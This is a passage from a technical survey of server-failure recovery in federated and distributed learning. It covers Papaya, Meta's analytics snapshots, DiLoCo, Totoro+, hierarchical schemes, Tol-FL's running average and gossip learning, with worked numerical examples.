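If Papaya's Coordinator fails, training continues. The Selectors and Aggregators keep using the last assignments they received, and clients already taking part continue their work. No new clients can join until the system has elected another Coordinator and that Coordinator has rebuilt the map from the Aggregators' reports. The rebuilding typically takes 30 seconds. In one experiment, a million updates arrived in 18.3 hours, or about 15 per second. At that rate, some 450 clients would finish during the 30 seconds without being replaced. Training would slow briefly, but no completed work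 would be lost.

### What happens to updates waiting in memory

An Aggregator crash can destroy completed work. Clients' updates go into a queue in the Aggregator's memory, and other threads add them to running totals. *Papaya* describes how the Coordinator reassigns the task but not what happens to the queue and the totals. They are probably lost, since both are in memory and the paper mentions no second copy.

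The loss would be small. With a new model after every 100 updates and 15 updates arriving per second, the server would need less than seven seconds to replace the updates in an unfinished batch. Clients that are still training might also lose their work, depending on whether the new Aggregator accepts updates intended for the old one.

Secure aggregation makes recovery harder. In Papaya, a trusted execution environment keeps the sum of the random masks that hide the clients' updates. The server has to use the same trusted environment from start to finish. *Papaya* notes that switching to another one effectively drops the clients, because the new one doesn't have the keys needed to read their messages. If the Aggregator crashes but the trusted environment survives, the sum still includes masks for updates that no longer exist. In either case, the simplest solution is to discard the batch and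 start another.

*LIFL* (Qi, Ramakrishnan and Lee, 2024) proposes keeping updates outside the aggregator, the process that combines them. Its platform runs each aggregator as a short-lived program that the cloud starts on demand. Incoming updates wait in a shared area of the machine's memory, and a replacement aggregator can start without copying any state from the one that failed. Waiting updates should therefore survive an aggregator crash, but not a power cut to the machine. For larger failures, the platform periodically saves the model to external storage.

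Qi and colleagues also say that Google's system stores updates in a separate, permanent message broker until an Aggregator is ready for them. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Bonawitz and colleagues, who don't mention a broker and say that the server can process updates as they arrive without storing them. According to Google's own account, when an Aggregator crashes, the updates it has received are lost.

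### Snapshots in Meta's analytics system

*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system for federated analytics, which computes statistics from data on people's phones instead of training a model. One such statistic is how long people in each city use an app on each day of the week. The paper reports a test on nearly 100 million Android phones. The system's structure comes from Papaya, but it saves partial results while a query is still running.

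The difference makes sense because a query's lost total is much harder to replace than a training task's lost batch. A training task can replace the batch within seconds by using other clients, but a query may collect data for days, and each phone reports to it only once.

Each query has an Aggregator and a trusted execution environment that adds up the phones' reports. The pair regularly stores a snapshot of its progress, and another pair can load the snapshot and continue. If the Coordinator fails, a new one reads the old one's state from permanent storage, whereas Papaya's Coordinator has to rebuild its map from reports. Phones resend a report until the server acknowledges it. A failure could still lose reports that the server acknowledged after the last snapshot. The server can prevent this by acknowledging reports only after the next snapshot, and Srinivas and colleagues note that more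 frequent snapshots reduce the risk.

The snapshots need protection because a partial total can reveal something about individuals. The system may store a partial result openly if it already meets the query's privacy requirements. Otherwise, it encrypts the snapshot so that only another trusted environment running the same program can read it. A separate group of trusted environments holds copies of the encryption key, and the snapshot becomes unreadable only if a majority of them fail. Copying a key takes far fewer resources than copying the data, so Meta can easily add more key holders.

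Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) design a similar recovery method for private federated learning, in which some of the clients act as auditors and approve each change of the server's state. The worst moment for a crash is after the auditors have signed a change but before the trusted environment has finished it. To make recovery possible, the trusted environment encrypts its next selection of clients with a recovery key and includes the encrypted selection in the evidence that the auditors see. After a crash, a new trusted environment checks the signatures, decrypts the selection and completes the change. They acknowledge that the method's security depends entirely on keeping the recovery key secret.

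### A central synchroniser for training across data centres

The same question has come up when companies want to train large language models on chips in several distant data centres. In one approach, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the copies are combined only occasionally, much as in Federated Averaging. One company owns all the data, so this isn't federated learning in the usual sense, but a central component may still hold the shared model.

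A Google team took this approach in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Groups of chips called learners train independently and exchange pieces of the model with a central "syncer", which holds the shared parameters and the optimiser state. The syncer can update the model after receiving data from as few as one learner, and it gives absent learners a weight of zero. Brendan McMahan, the first author of the paper that introduced Federated Averaging, advised the project.

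The team tested the design by simulating failures, assuming that each chip would fail once a year. In a system of 1.2 million chips, that means a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional method that also continues on the remaining chips after a failure. The models' average scores on text tests were almost the same, at 69.8 and 69.7.

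These results concern the learners, because the simulated failures affect the chips used for training. The syncer runs on ordinary processors that Douillard and colleagues call "highly stable", but they give no failure rate to support this. The description is plausible because the syncer does simple arithmetic on far fewer machines, but it is an assumption, like the one Blanchard and colleagues made about Krum's server.

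Two features of the system would limit the damage if the syncer failed. First, learners never wait for the syncer, so they could continue training for a while, although their copies of the model would drift apart. In ordinary federated learning, clients that have sent their updates have nothing to do until the server replies. Second, the team saves a checkpoint of the whole system. This is difficult while dozens of messages are in transit, because one machine's state might be saved after it receives a message and the sender's state before it sends that message. The team uses a standard algorithm by Chandy and Lamport to prevent such contradictions without stopping the training.

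*Agora* (2026) describes language-model training over the public internet, where machines and connections are much less dependable. Each copy of the model learns from its own data, and the copies stay similar by averaging a small, fixed share of their parameters from time to time. The averaging runs in the background, so a delay doesn't hold up the next training step, and training is less sensitive to a temporary failure when exchanging parameters. The copies would still drift apart if the averaging stopped for long.

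### Failures that restarting cannot fix

Automatic restarts work only while the operator has working machines to restart the processes on. Google can place actors in several geographic regions, which should help when one data centre loses power. But the Selectors, the locking service and the storage all belong to Google. A faulty configuration sent to every region, or a decision to close the service, could stop them all at once. The clients would then have no other server to connect to.

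Restarting also doesn't fix a server that runs but computes the wrong result. A heartbeat shows only that a process can still send messages, and if the error comes from a bug, the replacement process will run the same faulty program. To guard against such errors, Google requires engineers to build each training task from reviewed code and test it in simulation before the server accepts it. Engineers also compare the finished model with alternatives on real users' phones. Google carries out all of these checks itself. They should catch a model that has become clearly worse, but they are less likely to catch one that is good on average despite having lost the updates from one group of users.

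Before sending anything, a Papaya client can check that the server's trusted execution environment is running the published program. That program handles only the masks. The Aggregator, which adds up the updates and produces the new model, runs outside the environment, so clients can't verify it. The paper's security proof allows for a dishonest server that chooses which honest clients' updates to include. Clients can therefore be confident that the server won't see their individual updates, but they can't be sure that it will use them.

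The third gap concerns organisations without a data centre. A hospital network or a farming cooperative may run its server on one computer, with no locking service and no spare machines. Flotilla makes recovery easier for such groups, but they still have to provide a second server and remote storage, and keep the message broker running. In Flotilla's experiments, the broker ran on the same machine as the server for convenience, so a power cut would have stopped both.

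### Totoro+ and a separate master for each application

*Totoro+* (2026) argues against using a single Coordinator in edge networks, which are made up of the gateways, routers and small servers between people's devices and the cloud. The paper accepts that Google's and Meta's approach scales well inside data centres. But it argues that the edge may have millions of machines with many different owners, so no Coordinator can have complete information about the workload, and thousands of training tasks would have to queue for it. The objection is mainly about scale, but the proposed alternative also changes what happens when a server fails.

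Totoro+ gives each application its own server, called a master, and any machine in the network can take the role. Each machine has a number, and the system computes a number for each application from its name, its creator's public key and some random data. The machine whose number is closest to the application's becomes the master. If the application's number is 70 and the machines are numbered 12, 41, 68, 75 and 90, the master is machine 68. The other participants find it by sending messages addressed to 70, which the network passes along to the machine with the closest number. These messages' routes form a tree, and the machines along the way combine the updates as they travel towards the master.

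In every round, the master copies its training state to other machines, two by default. If machine 68 fails, the machines directly below it in the tree stop receiving its regular messages and send a new request addressed to 70. The request now reaches machine 75, which fetches the saved state from one of the copies and continues. The participants don't need to hold an election because the numbers already determine the successor. The original Totoro, published in 2024, could recover only from worker failures. The new version adds recovery of the master, among other additions.

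The paper tests recovery in a tree of 1,000 machines. Each time the number of simultaneous failures doubled, from 1 up to 128, recovery time rose by roughly the same amount. When 5% of the machines failed in many trees at once, recovery time stayed about the same however many trees were affected, because neighbouring machines can repair each tree without consulting a central Coordinator. The failed machines were chosen at random, and the results don't include a separate time for replacing a master. The experiments ran on 500 rented servers in Amazon's cloud, which imitated an edge network but had a much more reliable power supply than most real edge networks.

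Spreading the masters out limits the effect of any one failure. In a test with 500 applications on 1,000 machines, 99.5% of the machines were master for three applications or fewer. But Totoro+ keeps the copies on the machines physically closest to the master, where copying is fast and uses few resources. This choice is questionable because a flood or a local power cut could destroy the master and both copies together.

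If a master is still running but cut off from its neighbours, the machines below it will find a successor, while the old master may still be serving the participants that can reach it. The description of master recovery includes no mechanism, such as Google's locking service or Papaya's sequence numbers, for deciding which master should continue.

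## Tol-FL: hierarchical training that survives the loss of a cluster head

Katzef, Cullen and colleagues proposed Tol-FL in 2023 for devices on wireless networks, in response to research that assumes the server never fails. It divides the devices into clusters, each with a cluster head that aggregates for its group. The heads pass a running average along a chain, so the others can continue when one fails. Tol-FL has no single machine in charge of the model, whereas the production systems at Google and Meta and the edge network in *Totoro+* keep one in charge of each model and replace it quickly if it fails.

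Tol-FL is a form of hierarchical federated learning, in which intermediate aggregators each combine the updates from a group of clients, and the results are then combined. Ordinary hierarchies still depend on one server at the top.

### Server failures in a client–edge–cloud hierarchy

*Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-layer hierarchy of clients, edge servers and a cloud server. The edge servers are close to the clients, for example at mobile base stations, and each client belongs to one edge server. After every $\kappa_1$ training steps, each edge server averages its clients' models and returns the result to them. After every $\kappa_2$ of these edge averages, the cloud server averages the edge servers' models and sends the result to all edge servers and clients. Both averages give more weight to clients with more data,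 as in Federated Averaging.

This design is meant to speed up training. Liu and colleagues simulated 50 clients and five edge servers, and assumed that a message to the cloud takes ten times as long as one to the edge. When clients averaged only through the cloud, every 60 steps, they needed 386 seconds to reach 85% accuracy on handwritten digits. Adding an edge average every six steps cut this to 98 seconds. It also reduced the clients' energy use from 29.4 joules to 19. Averaging at the edge every 15 steps instead reduced it further, to 10.1 joules, because clients sent fewer messages.

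The paper doesn't discuss server failure, but the consequences are fairly easy to work out from the design. If one of the five edge servers crashes, its ten clients lose their only route to the cloud, and the model loses a fifth of its training data. The damage depends on how the data are distributed. In one simulated setting, the clients of each edge server hold all ten digits between them, so a crash removes a fifth of the examples of each digit. In another, the clients of each edge server hold only five digits between them, so some digit must appear under at most two edge servers. Losing the server with more of that digit's examples would remove at least half of them.

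If the cloud server crashes, the clients wait for a global model that never arrives. An engineer could let the edge servers carry on without the cloud server, which would have the same effect as increasing $\kappa_2$ for the length of the outage. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how far the models can drift from the path that centralised training would take. Part of this limit comes from differences between the edge servers' data and grows exponentially with the number of steps between cloud averages. That part disappears when the edge servers have similar data. In their experiments, less frequent cloud averages made almost no difference when the edge servers' data were similar, but slowed training when they weren't. A hierarchy could therefore survive a short cloud outage if its clusters have similar data. After a long outage, it would have five separate models, each trained on a fifth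 of the clients.

Adding edge servers to federated learning relieves the bottleneck at the central server, but the server at the top remains a single point of failure. Still, people sometimes present hierarchies as a solution to server failure. Vuknić (2025), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning*, introduces the approach after naming reliance on a single aggregator as one of two major limitations of ordinary federated learning. Google's tree of Aggregators also has a single Aggregator at the top, and works because other processes can restart it. More flexible hierarchies often keep a fixed server at the top too. In *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* (2026), drones regroup and choose new cluster heads as they move or their resources change, but a cloud server still combines the clusters' results.

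### Reassigning orphaned clients

A client whose edge server has failed still has its data and a recent copy of the model, so it can rejoin training through another server. Choosing that server is hard because the nearest one may be overloaded, and moving clients changes the mix of data in each cluster. *Towards Seamless Hierarchical Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2025) classifies the problem of assigning clients to edge servers as NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best assignment quickly in every large case. Practical systems therefore use an assignment that is good but not necessarily the best.

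In *Reactive Orchestration for Hierarchical Federated Learning Under a Communication Cost Budget* (2024), Čilić, Lackinger and colleagues give this job to a central program called an orchestrator. It monitors the machines and the model's accuracy, and computes a new arrangement when a node fails, a client joins or training gets worse. In one of their examples, when a single client joins, the orchestrator also moves four existing clients to a different aggregator.

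Each move has a one-time communication cost, since the client must fetch the model from its new aggregator and may have to download software. It also changes the communication cost of every later round. Čilić and colleagues calculate both by multiplying the amount of data sent over each network link by that link's cost per MB. Their experiments start with two clusters of four clients, a 3.3 MB model, and two local averages for each global one. Suppose each client's link to its own aggregator costs 10 units per MB, its link to the other aggregator costs 30, and each aggregator's link to the central server costs 100.

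| | Both aggregators working | One fails and its clients move |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' messages per global round | 528 units | 1,056 units |
| Aggregators' messages per global round | 660 units | 330 units |
| Total per global round | 1,188 units | 1,386 units |
| Global rounds on a budget of 100,000 units | 84 | 72 |

The move itself uses only 396 units if the clients already have the software. The longer links matter more because they use up the budget about 12 rounds sooner. The move is still probably better than training without half the clients, particularly if the two clusters hold different kinds of data.

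The orchestrator's speed after a failure is less clear. In tests it detected the removal of a node in 0.5 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for a new arrival, and Čilić and colleagues say that it can then quickly rearrange the clients. But after a node leaves, their algorithm waits for a set number of rounds, five in the experiments, to see how training goes without it. This makes sense when a client leaves, but after an aggregator failure it would keep a whole cluster out of training for five rounds. The algorithm can also undo a change that makes the model worse, but this doesn't help if the old arrangement depended on the failed aggregator. The experiments only add clients, so they don't show how quickly the orchestrator recovers from a failure.

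The orchestrator also has to keep running. *Totoro+* avoids this dependence by letting machines that lose their parent (the machine above them in the tree) find a new one themselves, just as they find a new master. In a wider tree, where each machine can have up to 32 others below it instead of eight, models travel faster, but a replacement has more connections to rebuild and may become a bottleneck.

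Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) propose a hierarchy in which clients in areas covered by several base stations can communicate with several edge servers at once. They designed it to make training more efficient on modern mobile networks, but it would also let these clients keep participating through another server if one crashed. Clients covered by only one base station would not have this backup.

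The role of global aggregator can also be reassigned. *Adaptive UAV Assisted Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) uses drones as the intermediate aggregators. When drones disconnect, the system repositions the others and selects one to do the global aggregation. This deals with the weakness in the standard hierarchy, but some component still has to select the global aggregator.

### How the running average works

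Tol-FL needs no permanent top server because the cluster heads do the global averaging. Each device first computes a gradient on its own data, and each head averages the gradients in its cluster. The first head then sends its average to the second, along with the number of training examples used to compute it. The second head merges this with its own cluster's average and sends the result to the third, and so on. The last head computes the average for the whole network and broadcasts it, and all the devices use it to take the same training step.

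Let $n_i$ be the number of examples in cluster i and $g_i$ the cluster's average gradient. Head i receives a running count $s_{i-1}$ and a running mean $\bar g_{i-1}$ from the head before it, and computes

$$s_i = s_{i-1} + n_i, \qquad \bar g_i = \frac{s_{i-1}\,\bar g_{i-1} + n_i\, g_i}{s_i}$$

In the paper's pseudocode, the first head starts from a count of zero. Katzef and colleagues also print a single formula for the final result, but its answer differs from the pseudocode's. The example below has three clusters, with 100, 300 and 600 examples.

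| Head | Examples in cluster | Cluster's gradient | Running count | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 400 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 600 | 3 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

The final value of 2.5 is what a central server would get by averaging all 1,000 examples at once. The order of the heads doesn't matter, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the second head fails and the first sends its result straight to the third, the answer is (100 × 1 + 600 × 3) / 700, or about 2.71. This is the correct average for the remaining clusters, but it leaves out the second cluster's data.

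Tol-FL also makes recovery easier because every device holds the current model at the end of each round. The devices can keep identical copies of the optimiser state too, since they all receive the same gradient. The surviving devices therefore already have the information that would have to be restored from a checkpoint after a central server crashed, provided that they received every broadcast.

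### Choosing the number of clusters

When the number of clusters, k, is 1, Tol-FL is the same as standard federated learning, in which a single head averages every device's gradients. When k equals the number of devices, N, every device is its own head, and the running mean passes through all of them in turn.

The table shows the trade-off for 12 devices in clusters of equal size, assuming that each head has an independent 5% chance of failing during training and that the members of a cluster can send their gradients at the same time.

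| Clusters | Steps in sequence before the broadcast | Devices lost if one head fails | Chance that at least one head fails | Chance that every head fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 46% | Practically zero |

Adding clusters doesn't reduce the average number of devices lost to head failures, which is 0.6 in all three cases. But with one cluster, there is a 5% chance that training stops completely, whereas with three, training usually continues on two thirds of the devices after a failure. Three clusters are better for most applications, since a slightly worse model is usually better than none.

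A long chain is slow because each head has to wait for the one before it, and it has more places where it can fail. An intermediate value of k therefore makes sense for a network where devices fail fairly often but messages are slow.

As with redundant aggregators, these figures assume independent failures, so an operator who can choose the heads should spread them out.

### When a head fails partway through a round

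The arithmetic works for any set of surviving clusters, but the heads have to agree on which clusters survive. Katzef and colleagues don't explain how a head detects a break in the middle of the chain. The simplest method is probably a time limit, where the first head sends its running mean to the second and tries the third if no acknowledgement arrives in time.

This works if the second head crashed before receiving the message. If it crashed after acknowledging the message but before passing on its result, the first cluster's contribution is also lost. The first head can prevent this loss by keeping a copy of the message until it receives confirmation that the whole round has finished.

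A slow head causes a different problem. Suppose the second head is working but misses the time limit, so the first sends its mean of 1 to the third. The second head then finishes and sends its own result, 1.75, which also includes the first cluster. If the third head merges both, it counts the first cluster twice and gets 2.36 instead of 2.5. The round still finishes normally, so nothing would look wrong. If each message listed the clusters it included, the third head could recognise the overlap and discard the result that covers fewer clusters.

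The last head broadcasts the final mean gradient to the devices. If it crashes before the broadcast, the second head still has a valid mean for the first two clusters, but it needs a rule for broadcasting in the last head's place. A crash during the broadcast is worse because only some devices may receive the gradient. Suppose the model's single parameter is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Devices that receive the gradient of 2.5 move to 1.75, while the rest stay at 2.0. In the next round, the devices compute gradients for two different models, and the heads average them as if they came from one.

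An engineer could fix this by numbering the rounds and having each device report which round its latest model came from. A device that has fallen behind could then copy the current model from a neighbour. This is not very difficult, but a working system needs it, and it resembles the coordination that Google and Meta already built around their servers.

### The anomaly-detection experiments

Katzef and colleagues tested Tol-FL on anomaly detection, which a wireless network might use to find faulty equipment or an intruder. Their model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs unfamiliar examples less accurately than normal ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

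The Tol-FL experiments compared the methods on four datasets with no failure, with a client failure and with a server failure. The failures happened after epoch 50, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. A server failure meant losing the only aggregator in standard federated learning, or a cluster head in Tol-FL.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Tol-FL had an AUROC of 0.85 after a server failure, compared with 0.65 for standard federated learning. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

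Some baselines that train several models instead of one scored higher than Tol-FL in certain comparisons. This may be because a separate model for each group of similar clients can learn a narrower definition of normal, which makes anomalies easier to recognise. With these methods, however, the operator has to decide which model each device should use.

Katzef and colleagues also compared how much data different methods send. Their figures are 28.3, 21.0 and 12.8 MB per epoch, so the choice of method can more than halve the traffic. They list reduced communication among Tol-FL's advantages over earlier methods. On a wireless network this could matter almost as much as accuracy, because sending data drains batteries.

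### A comparison with a server that restarts

The experiment's main weakness is that the standard baseline never restarts its server. After epoch 50, Tol-FL's surviving clusters continue to share updates, while the standard method can't combine them. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 therefore measures the benefit of continuing to share updates over stopping permanently. It doesn't show that Tol-FL is better than a central server with ordinary recovery.

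With *Flotilla*, for example, another server can resume training from the last checkpoint after a crash. If the baseline had saved a checkpoint after each epoch and recovered this way, it would have lost at most one epoch of work and probably finished close to the score it reached without a failure. It would also have kept all its clients, whereas Tol-FL loses a cluster.

Permanent failure is still a realistic test for some networks. If the server is a sensor in a field and its battery dies, it may be weeks before anyone can replace it. But even then the clients have recent copies of the model, so one of them could take over as the server. A baseline that allowed this would better test whether the chain of heads is worth the extra complexity.

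### Clusters that lose their head

When a head fails in Tol-FL, no new head replaces it, so its whole cluster drops out even if the other members still work and have useful data. In the three-cluster example, losing the third head removes 600 of the 1,000 examples and lowers the final gradient from 2.5 to 1.75. A second failure would leave one cluster training alone. Tol-FL therefore survives individual failures well but gets steadily weaker over a long run.

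This limitation seems unnecessary, because each member of the cluster already has the current model. The members would only have to agree on a new head and tell the neighbouring heads where to send their messages. Other systems do replace lost aggregators. *FBFL* (2025) simulated 50 devices in four areas and shut down two randomly chosen aggregators once training had settled. The devices chose replacements, with no significant change in training or validation results. In *HEAL* (2026), the remaining aggregators temporarily take over the failed aggregator's clients until a new one emerges, typically within two cycles.

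Another way to avoid losing a cluster is to divide the model, rather than the clients, among the aggregators. *ERIS* (2026) assigns each aggregator a slice of the model, and every client sends each aggregator the matching part of its update. If one of ten aggregators failed, a hierarchy would lose a tenth of the clients, whereas ERIS would miss an update to a tenth of the model's parameters and still update the rest using every client's data. This is especially useful when the data are non-i.i.d., since no group of clients is lost.

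In the ERIS experiments, dropping aggregators at random mainly slowed training. Accuracy fell only when more than 70% were missing, because training then reached its limit of 200 rounds before the model had finished improving. But the missing aggregators changed at random every round, so each slice soon received another update. If one aggregator failed permanently, its slice would receive no updates until another machine took over. ERIS therefore copes well with brief interruptions but, like Tol-FL, still needs a replacement procedure for lasting crashes.

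### Dishonest heads

Katzef and colleagues don't consider Byzantine heads, and the running mean gives such a head a lot of power over the final gradient. In the example, the second head could report a mean of 100 based on 400,000 examples, when the true count at that point is 400. After the third head correctly adds its 600 examples, the final gradient is 99.9. The second head needs no information about the third cluster, because its false count outweighs whatever comes later. A limit on the number of examples that each cluster may report would reduce the damage, but the head could still send a very large gradient.

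The last head can even ignore the chain and broadcast any value, or send different values to different devices, as a Byzantine central server can. The other heads would have trouble proving that anything was wrong, because each has seen only part of the calculation. Dividing the server's work among more devices makes Tol-FL safer against crashes but gives an attacker more targets.

Robust aggregation rules help only inside the clusters. A head could use Krum to choose among its members' gradients, although the cluster would need at least five devices to tolerate one attacker. Krum can't protect the chain, because it has to compare separate updates, and each head receives only a mixture of the earlier ones. The heads could instead all send their clusters' averages to one another, so that each could run Krum and check the result. But this would require many more messages, and Krum might reject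 an honest cluster because its data were unusual.

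## Gossip learning: training without an aggregator

Gossip learning removes the aggregator. Each participant, or peer, keeps its own copy of the model, trains it on local data and sends it directly to other peers, which average it with their own. Tol-FL also works without a permanent server, but one broken link in its chain of cluster heads can delay the round. In gossip learning, no peer waits for a message from any particular machine, so training continues whichever one fails. However, the network produces many slightly different models instead of one, and the peers must do several of the server's jobs.

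### How the protocol works

Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011), in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, designed the method for networks where each peer holds a single record, such as one person's profile. Every peer runs the same program:

1. At regular intervals, the peer sends its newest model to a random peer.
2. The receiver merges the incoming model with another one by averaging their parameters.
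3. The receiver trains the merged model on its own data and stores the result as its newest model.

The peers don't need to coordinate their timing. In the 2011 version, the receiver merges the two models that reached it most recently. Later versions merge the incoming model with the receiver's own, and give more weight to the one with more training:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{t\,w + t_r\,w_r}{t + t_r}, \qquad t \leftarrow \max(t, t_r)$$

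Here $w$ is the receiver's model and $t$ is its age, the number of examples used to train it. The incoming model and its age are $w_r$ and $t_r$.

Merging makes learning much faster. An unmerged model moves through the network, learning from one peer at a time. When peers merge models, the number of earlier models that contribute to a peer's current one roughly doubles in each cycle, reaching about 1,000 after ten cycles. Ormándi and colleagues show that an average of linear models makes the same prediction as a weighted vote among them, so peers can benefit from many models while sending only one. This equivalence doesn't extend to neural networks, where averaging often works but has no such guarantee.

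They also simulated severe failures in which the network lost half of all messages and delayed the rest by up to ten cycles, while 10% of the peers were offline at any moment. Training was roughly ten times slower, because only half of the messages arrived and those took about five cycles, but the models still converged to the correct result. Peers that came back online still had their old models, so the test covers temporary absences rather than permanent crashes.

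### Peer sampling and the speed of mixing

To send a model to a random peer, a participant needs addresses to choose from. A central directory could provide them, but it would be another single point of failure. Gossip systems instead use peer sampling, in which each peer keeps a short, constantly changing list of other peers' addresses. Ormándi and colleagues use a protocol called Newscast, which adds around 20 addresses to each message that carries a model, so it needs no separate messages. Peers replace old entries with recent ones, so when a peer crashes and stops announcing itself, its address gradually disappears from the lists.

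In many networks, a peer can contact only certain neighbours, and the pattern of these connections affects how fast the models mix. In a ring of 100 peers, information takes 50 steps to reach the opposite side. If each peer has 20 random neighbours instead, almost every other peer is within two steps. Mixing takes several cycles even when every peer can contact every other, because each one sends only one model per cycle.

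The pattern of connections also determines how much damage crashes do. Two crashes can split a ring into separate groups, which would train different models without detecting the split. A network with many random connections is much harder to split.

### What remains after a peer crashes

Suppose four peers each hold a model with a single parameter, with values 0, 4, 8 and 12. Their average is 6. To keep the example simple, the peers do no training and only average in pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. After one round they hold 2, 2, 10 and 10.

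If the peer whose starting value was 12 now crashes, the survivors hold 2, 2 and 10, which average 4.67. If the crashed peer had never taken part, the average of the other three would be 4. Some of its contribution remains because its partner's model includes half of its starting value.

However, the crash also destroys part of the partner's contribution. In the survivors' average, the starting values 0 and 4 each have a weight of one third, while 8 and 12 each have only one sixth, because half of the third peer's value was in the model that disappeared. If the survivors keep averaging in pairs, they all approach 4.67, and they could not tell from their models that the 8 is underweighted.

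A second round before the crash would have prevented this loss. If each peer with a 2 had averaged with a peer holding a 10, all four would have held 6, and any one of them could have crashed without changing the result. Fast mixing therefore works as a kind of backup, but the crashed peer's influence eventually fades as the survivors continue to train on their own data. If the lost data were unusual, the models will probably get worse at handling similar cases.

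Unlike in the example, gossip messages usually go in one direction, so only the receiver changes its model. If the peer with 12 sends its model to the peer with 8, the receiver moves to 10 while the sender stays at 12, and the average of all four rises from 6 to 6.5. Over many random exchanges these shifts largely cancel out, but the final model depends slightly on who happened to contact whom.

### How gossip compares with a working server

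One might expect gossip learning to be less efficient than federated learning, because information takes longer to reach every device. Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity (2019), in *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning*, tested this in simulations with 100 and 1,000 devices. The devices learned to recognise spam, handwritten digits and, from phone sensor data, activities such as walking. Both methods used the same total communication, and each gossip peer had 20 fixed random neighbours.

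To make churn realistic, Hegedűs and colleagues replayed records from 1,191 phone users. They counted a phone as online only while it was charging and had a good connection. About 20% of the phones were online at any moment, and they stayed online for an average of 81 minutes at a time. In the harder setting, sending a full model took 172 seconds, so phones often disconnected before a transfer finished.

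Federated learning did better than gossip learning when devices sent complete models. When they sent only a small random share of the parameters to save bandwidth, gossip did better on two of the three datasets and was competitive on the third. Gossip gained more from this compression because peers could apply it to every message, whereas the server still sent out the full model. Churn favoured federated learning in the long run, because a phone that came back online got the latest model from the server, while a returning gossip peer still had an old model and might pass it on.

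*Decentralized learning works*, a larger 2021 study by the same researchers, added bursts of communication and a method for controlling the flow of gossip messages, and again varied the network size and the distribution of data. The best versions of gossip learning performed about as well overall as the best versions of federated learning. This result challenged the assumption that training without a server must be less efficient.

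The 2019 simulations assumed a server that had unlimited bandwidth and never failed, so they measure what peers lose by doing without a working server. They don't measure the benefit of gossip when a server crashes, which depends on how long the server would stay down. The models were also simple linear classifiers, far smaller than most models in use today.

A more recent comparison, *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (Ozturk, Atli and colleagues, 2026), uses a neural network trained to recognise cancer in images of breast tissue, which were divided among six simulated participants. The table gives the results after up to five rounds with non-i.i.d. data, and the total traffic for all five rounds.

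| Method | AUROC | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip in a ring | 0.8455 | 22.63 MB |
| Gossip with three neighbours each | 0.8678 | 33.94 MB |
| Gossip with everyone connected | 0.8751 | 56.56 MB |
| Federated Averaging | 0.8801 | 22.63 MB |
| Ring gossip plus a server every second round | 0.8811 | 31.68 MB |

Gossip scored higher with more connections, but even the fully connected version scored slightly below Federated Averaging and sent 2.5 times as much data. The ring scored low partly because of its tuning. Halving the learning rate raised its score to 0.8770, higher than the fully connected network's score at the original rate. When Ozturk and colleagues repeated the experiment with three new divisions of the data, the ring averaged 0.9018 and Federated Averaging 0.9082. A small federation would probably lose little accuracy by giving up its server if it tuned gossip properly.

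The hybrid in the last row is interesting for an organisation with an unreliable server. The participants gossip in every round, and the server averages their models only in rounds 2 and 4. If the server crashed, the participants could continue as an ordinary ring. Ozturk and colleagues didn't test any failures, so this advantage is likely but unmeasured. *HEAL*, in which peers elect hubs to aggregate models, is another compromise between gossip and a fixed server.

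Larger networks can save resources by leaving most peers idle in each round. *Decentralized Learning Made Practical with Client Sampling* (2023) presents Plexus, a system in which the peers themselves select a small group of available participants to train each round, then combine that group's models. In simulations with realistic device speeds, network delays and availability, Plexus reached its target accuracy 1.2 to 8.3 times faster than the methods it was compared with and sent 2.4 to 15.3 times less data. In *Practical Federated Learning without a Server*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2025) report that their approach reduced the resources needed for convergence by a factor of 30.5 to 77.9 compared with conventional decentralised learning.

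### Stream Learning and the loss of the most accurate peers

The flow control in the 2021 study led to the Partitioned Token Gossip Learning (PTGL) protocol. It divides the model into fixed parts and sends one part at a time, which keeps messages small. Each peer has a counter for every part. When the peer skips a chance to send a part, that part's counter rises, which makes the peer more likely to send it next time. The counter falls when an incoming message triggers extra ones. This keeps peers from going quiet or flooding the network.

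In *Stream Learning*, Mathieu, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked whether the counters are necessary. They borrowed an idea from peer-to-peer video streaming, where viewers pass on pieces of a video and must choose which piece to send next. Under their best rule, a peer sends the least-trained part of its model to a random neighbour. If the ages of three parts are 900, 400 and 700, the peer sends the second. Sending the most-trained part instead worked badly with non-i.i.d. data because the same parts kept circulating while the others stagnated.

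The experiments simulated 100 peers that learned to recognise handwritten digits or to identify activities from phone sensor data. With similar data on every peer, the new rule and PTGL performed equally well. With highly non-i.i.d. data and every peer connected to every other, the new rule beat PTGL by 12.15 percentage points on digits and 14.38 on activities.

Much of this lead seems to come from how the simulation handled messages. A peer could process only one incoming model part per round, which put PTGL at a disadvantage because it sends messages in bursts. When Mathieu and colleagues let peers merge all waiting messages at once, PTGL gained about ten points on each task and the new rule gained almost nothing. That cut the new rule's lead to roughly two points on digits and five on activities.

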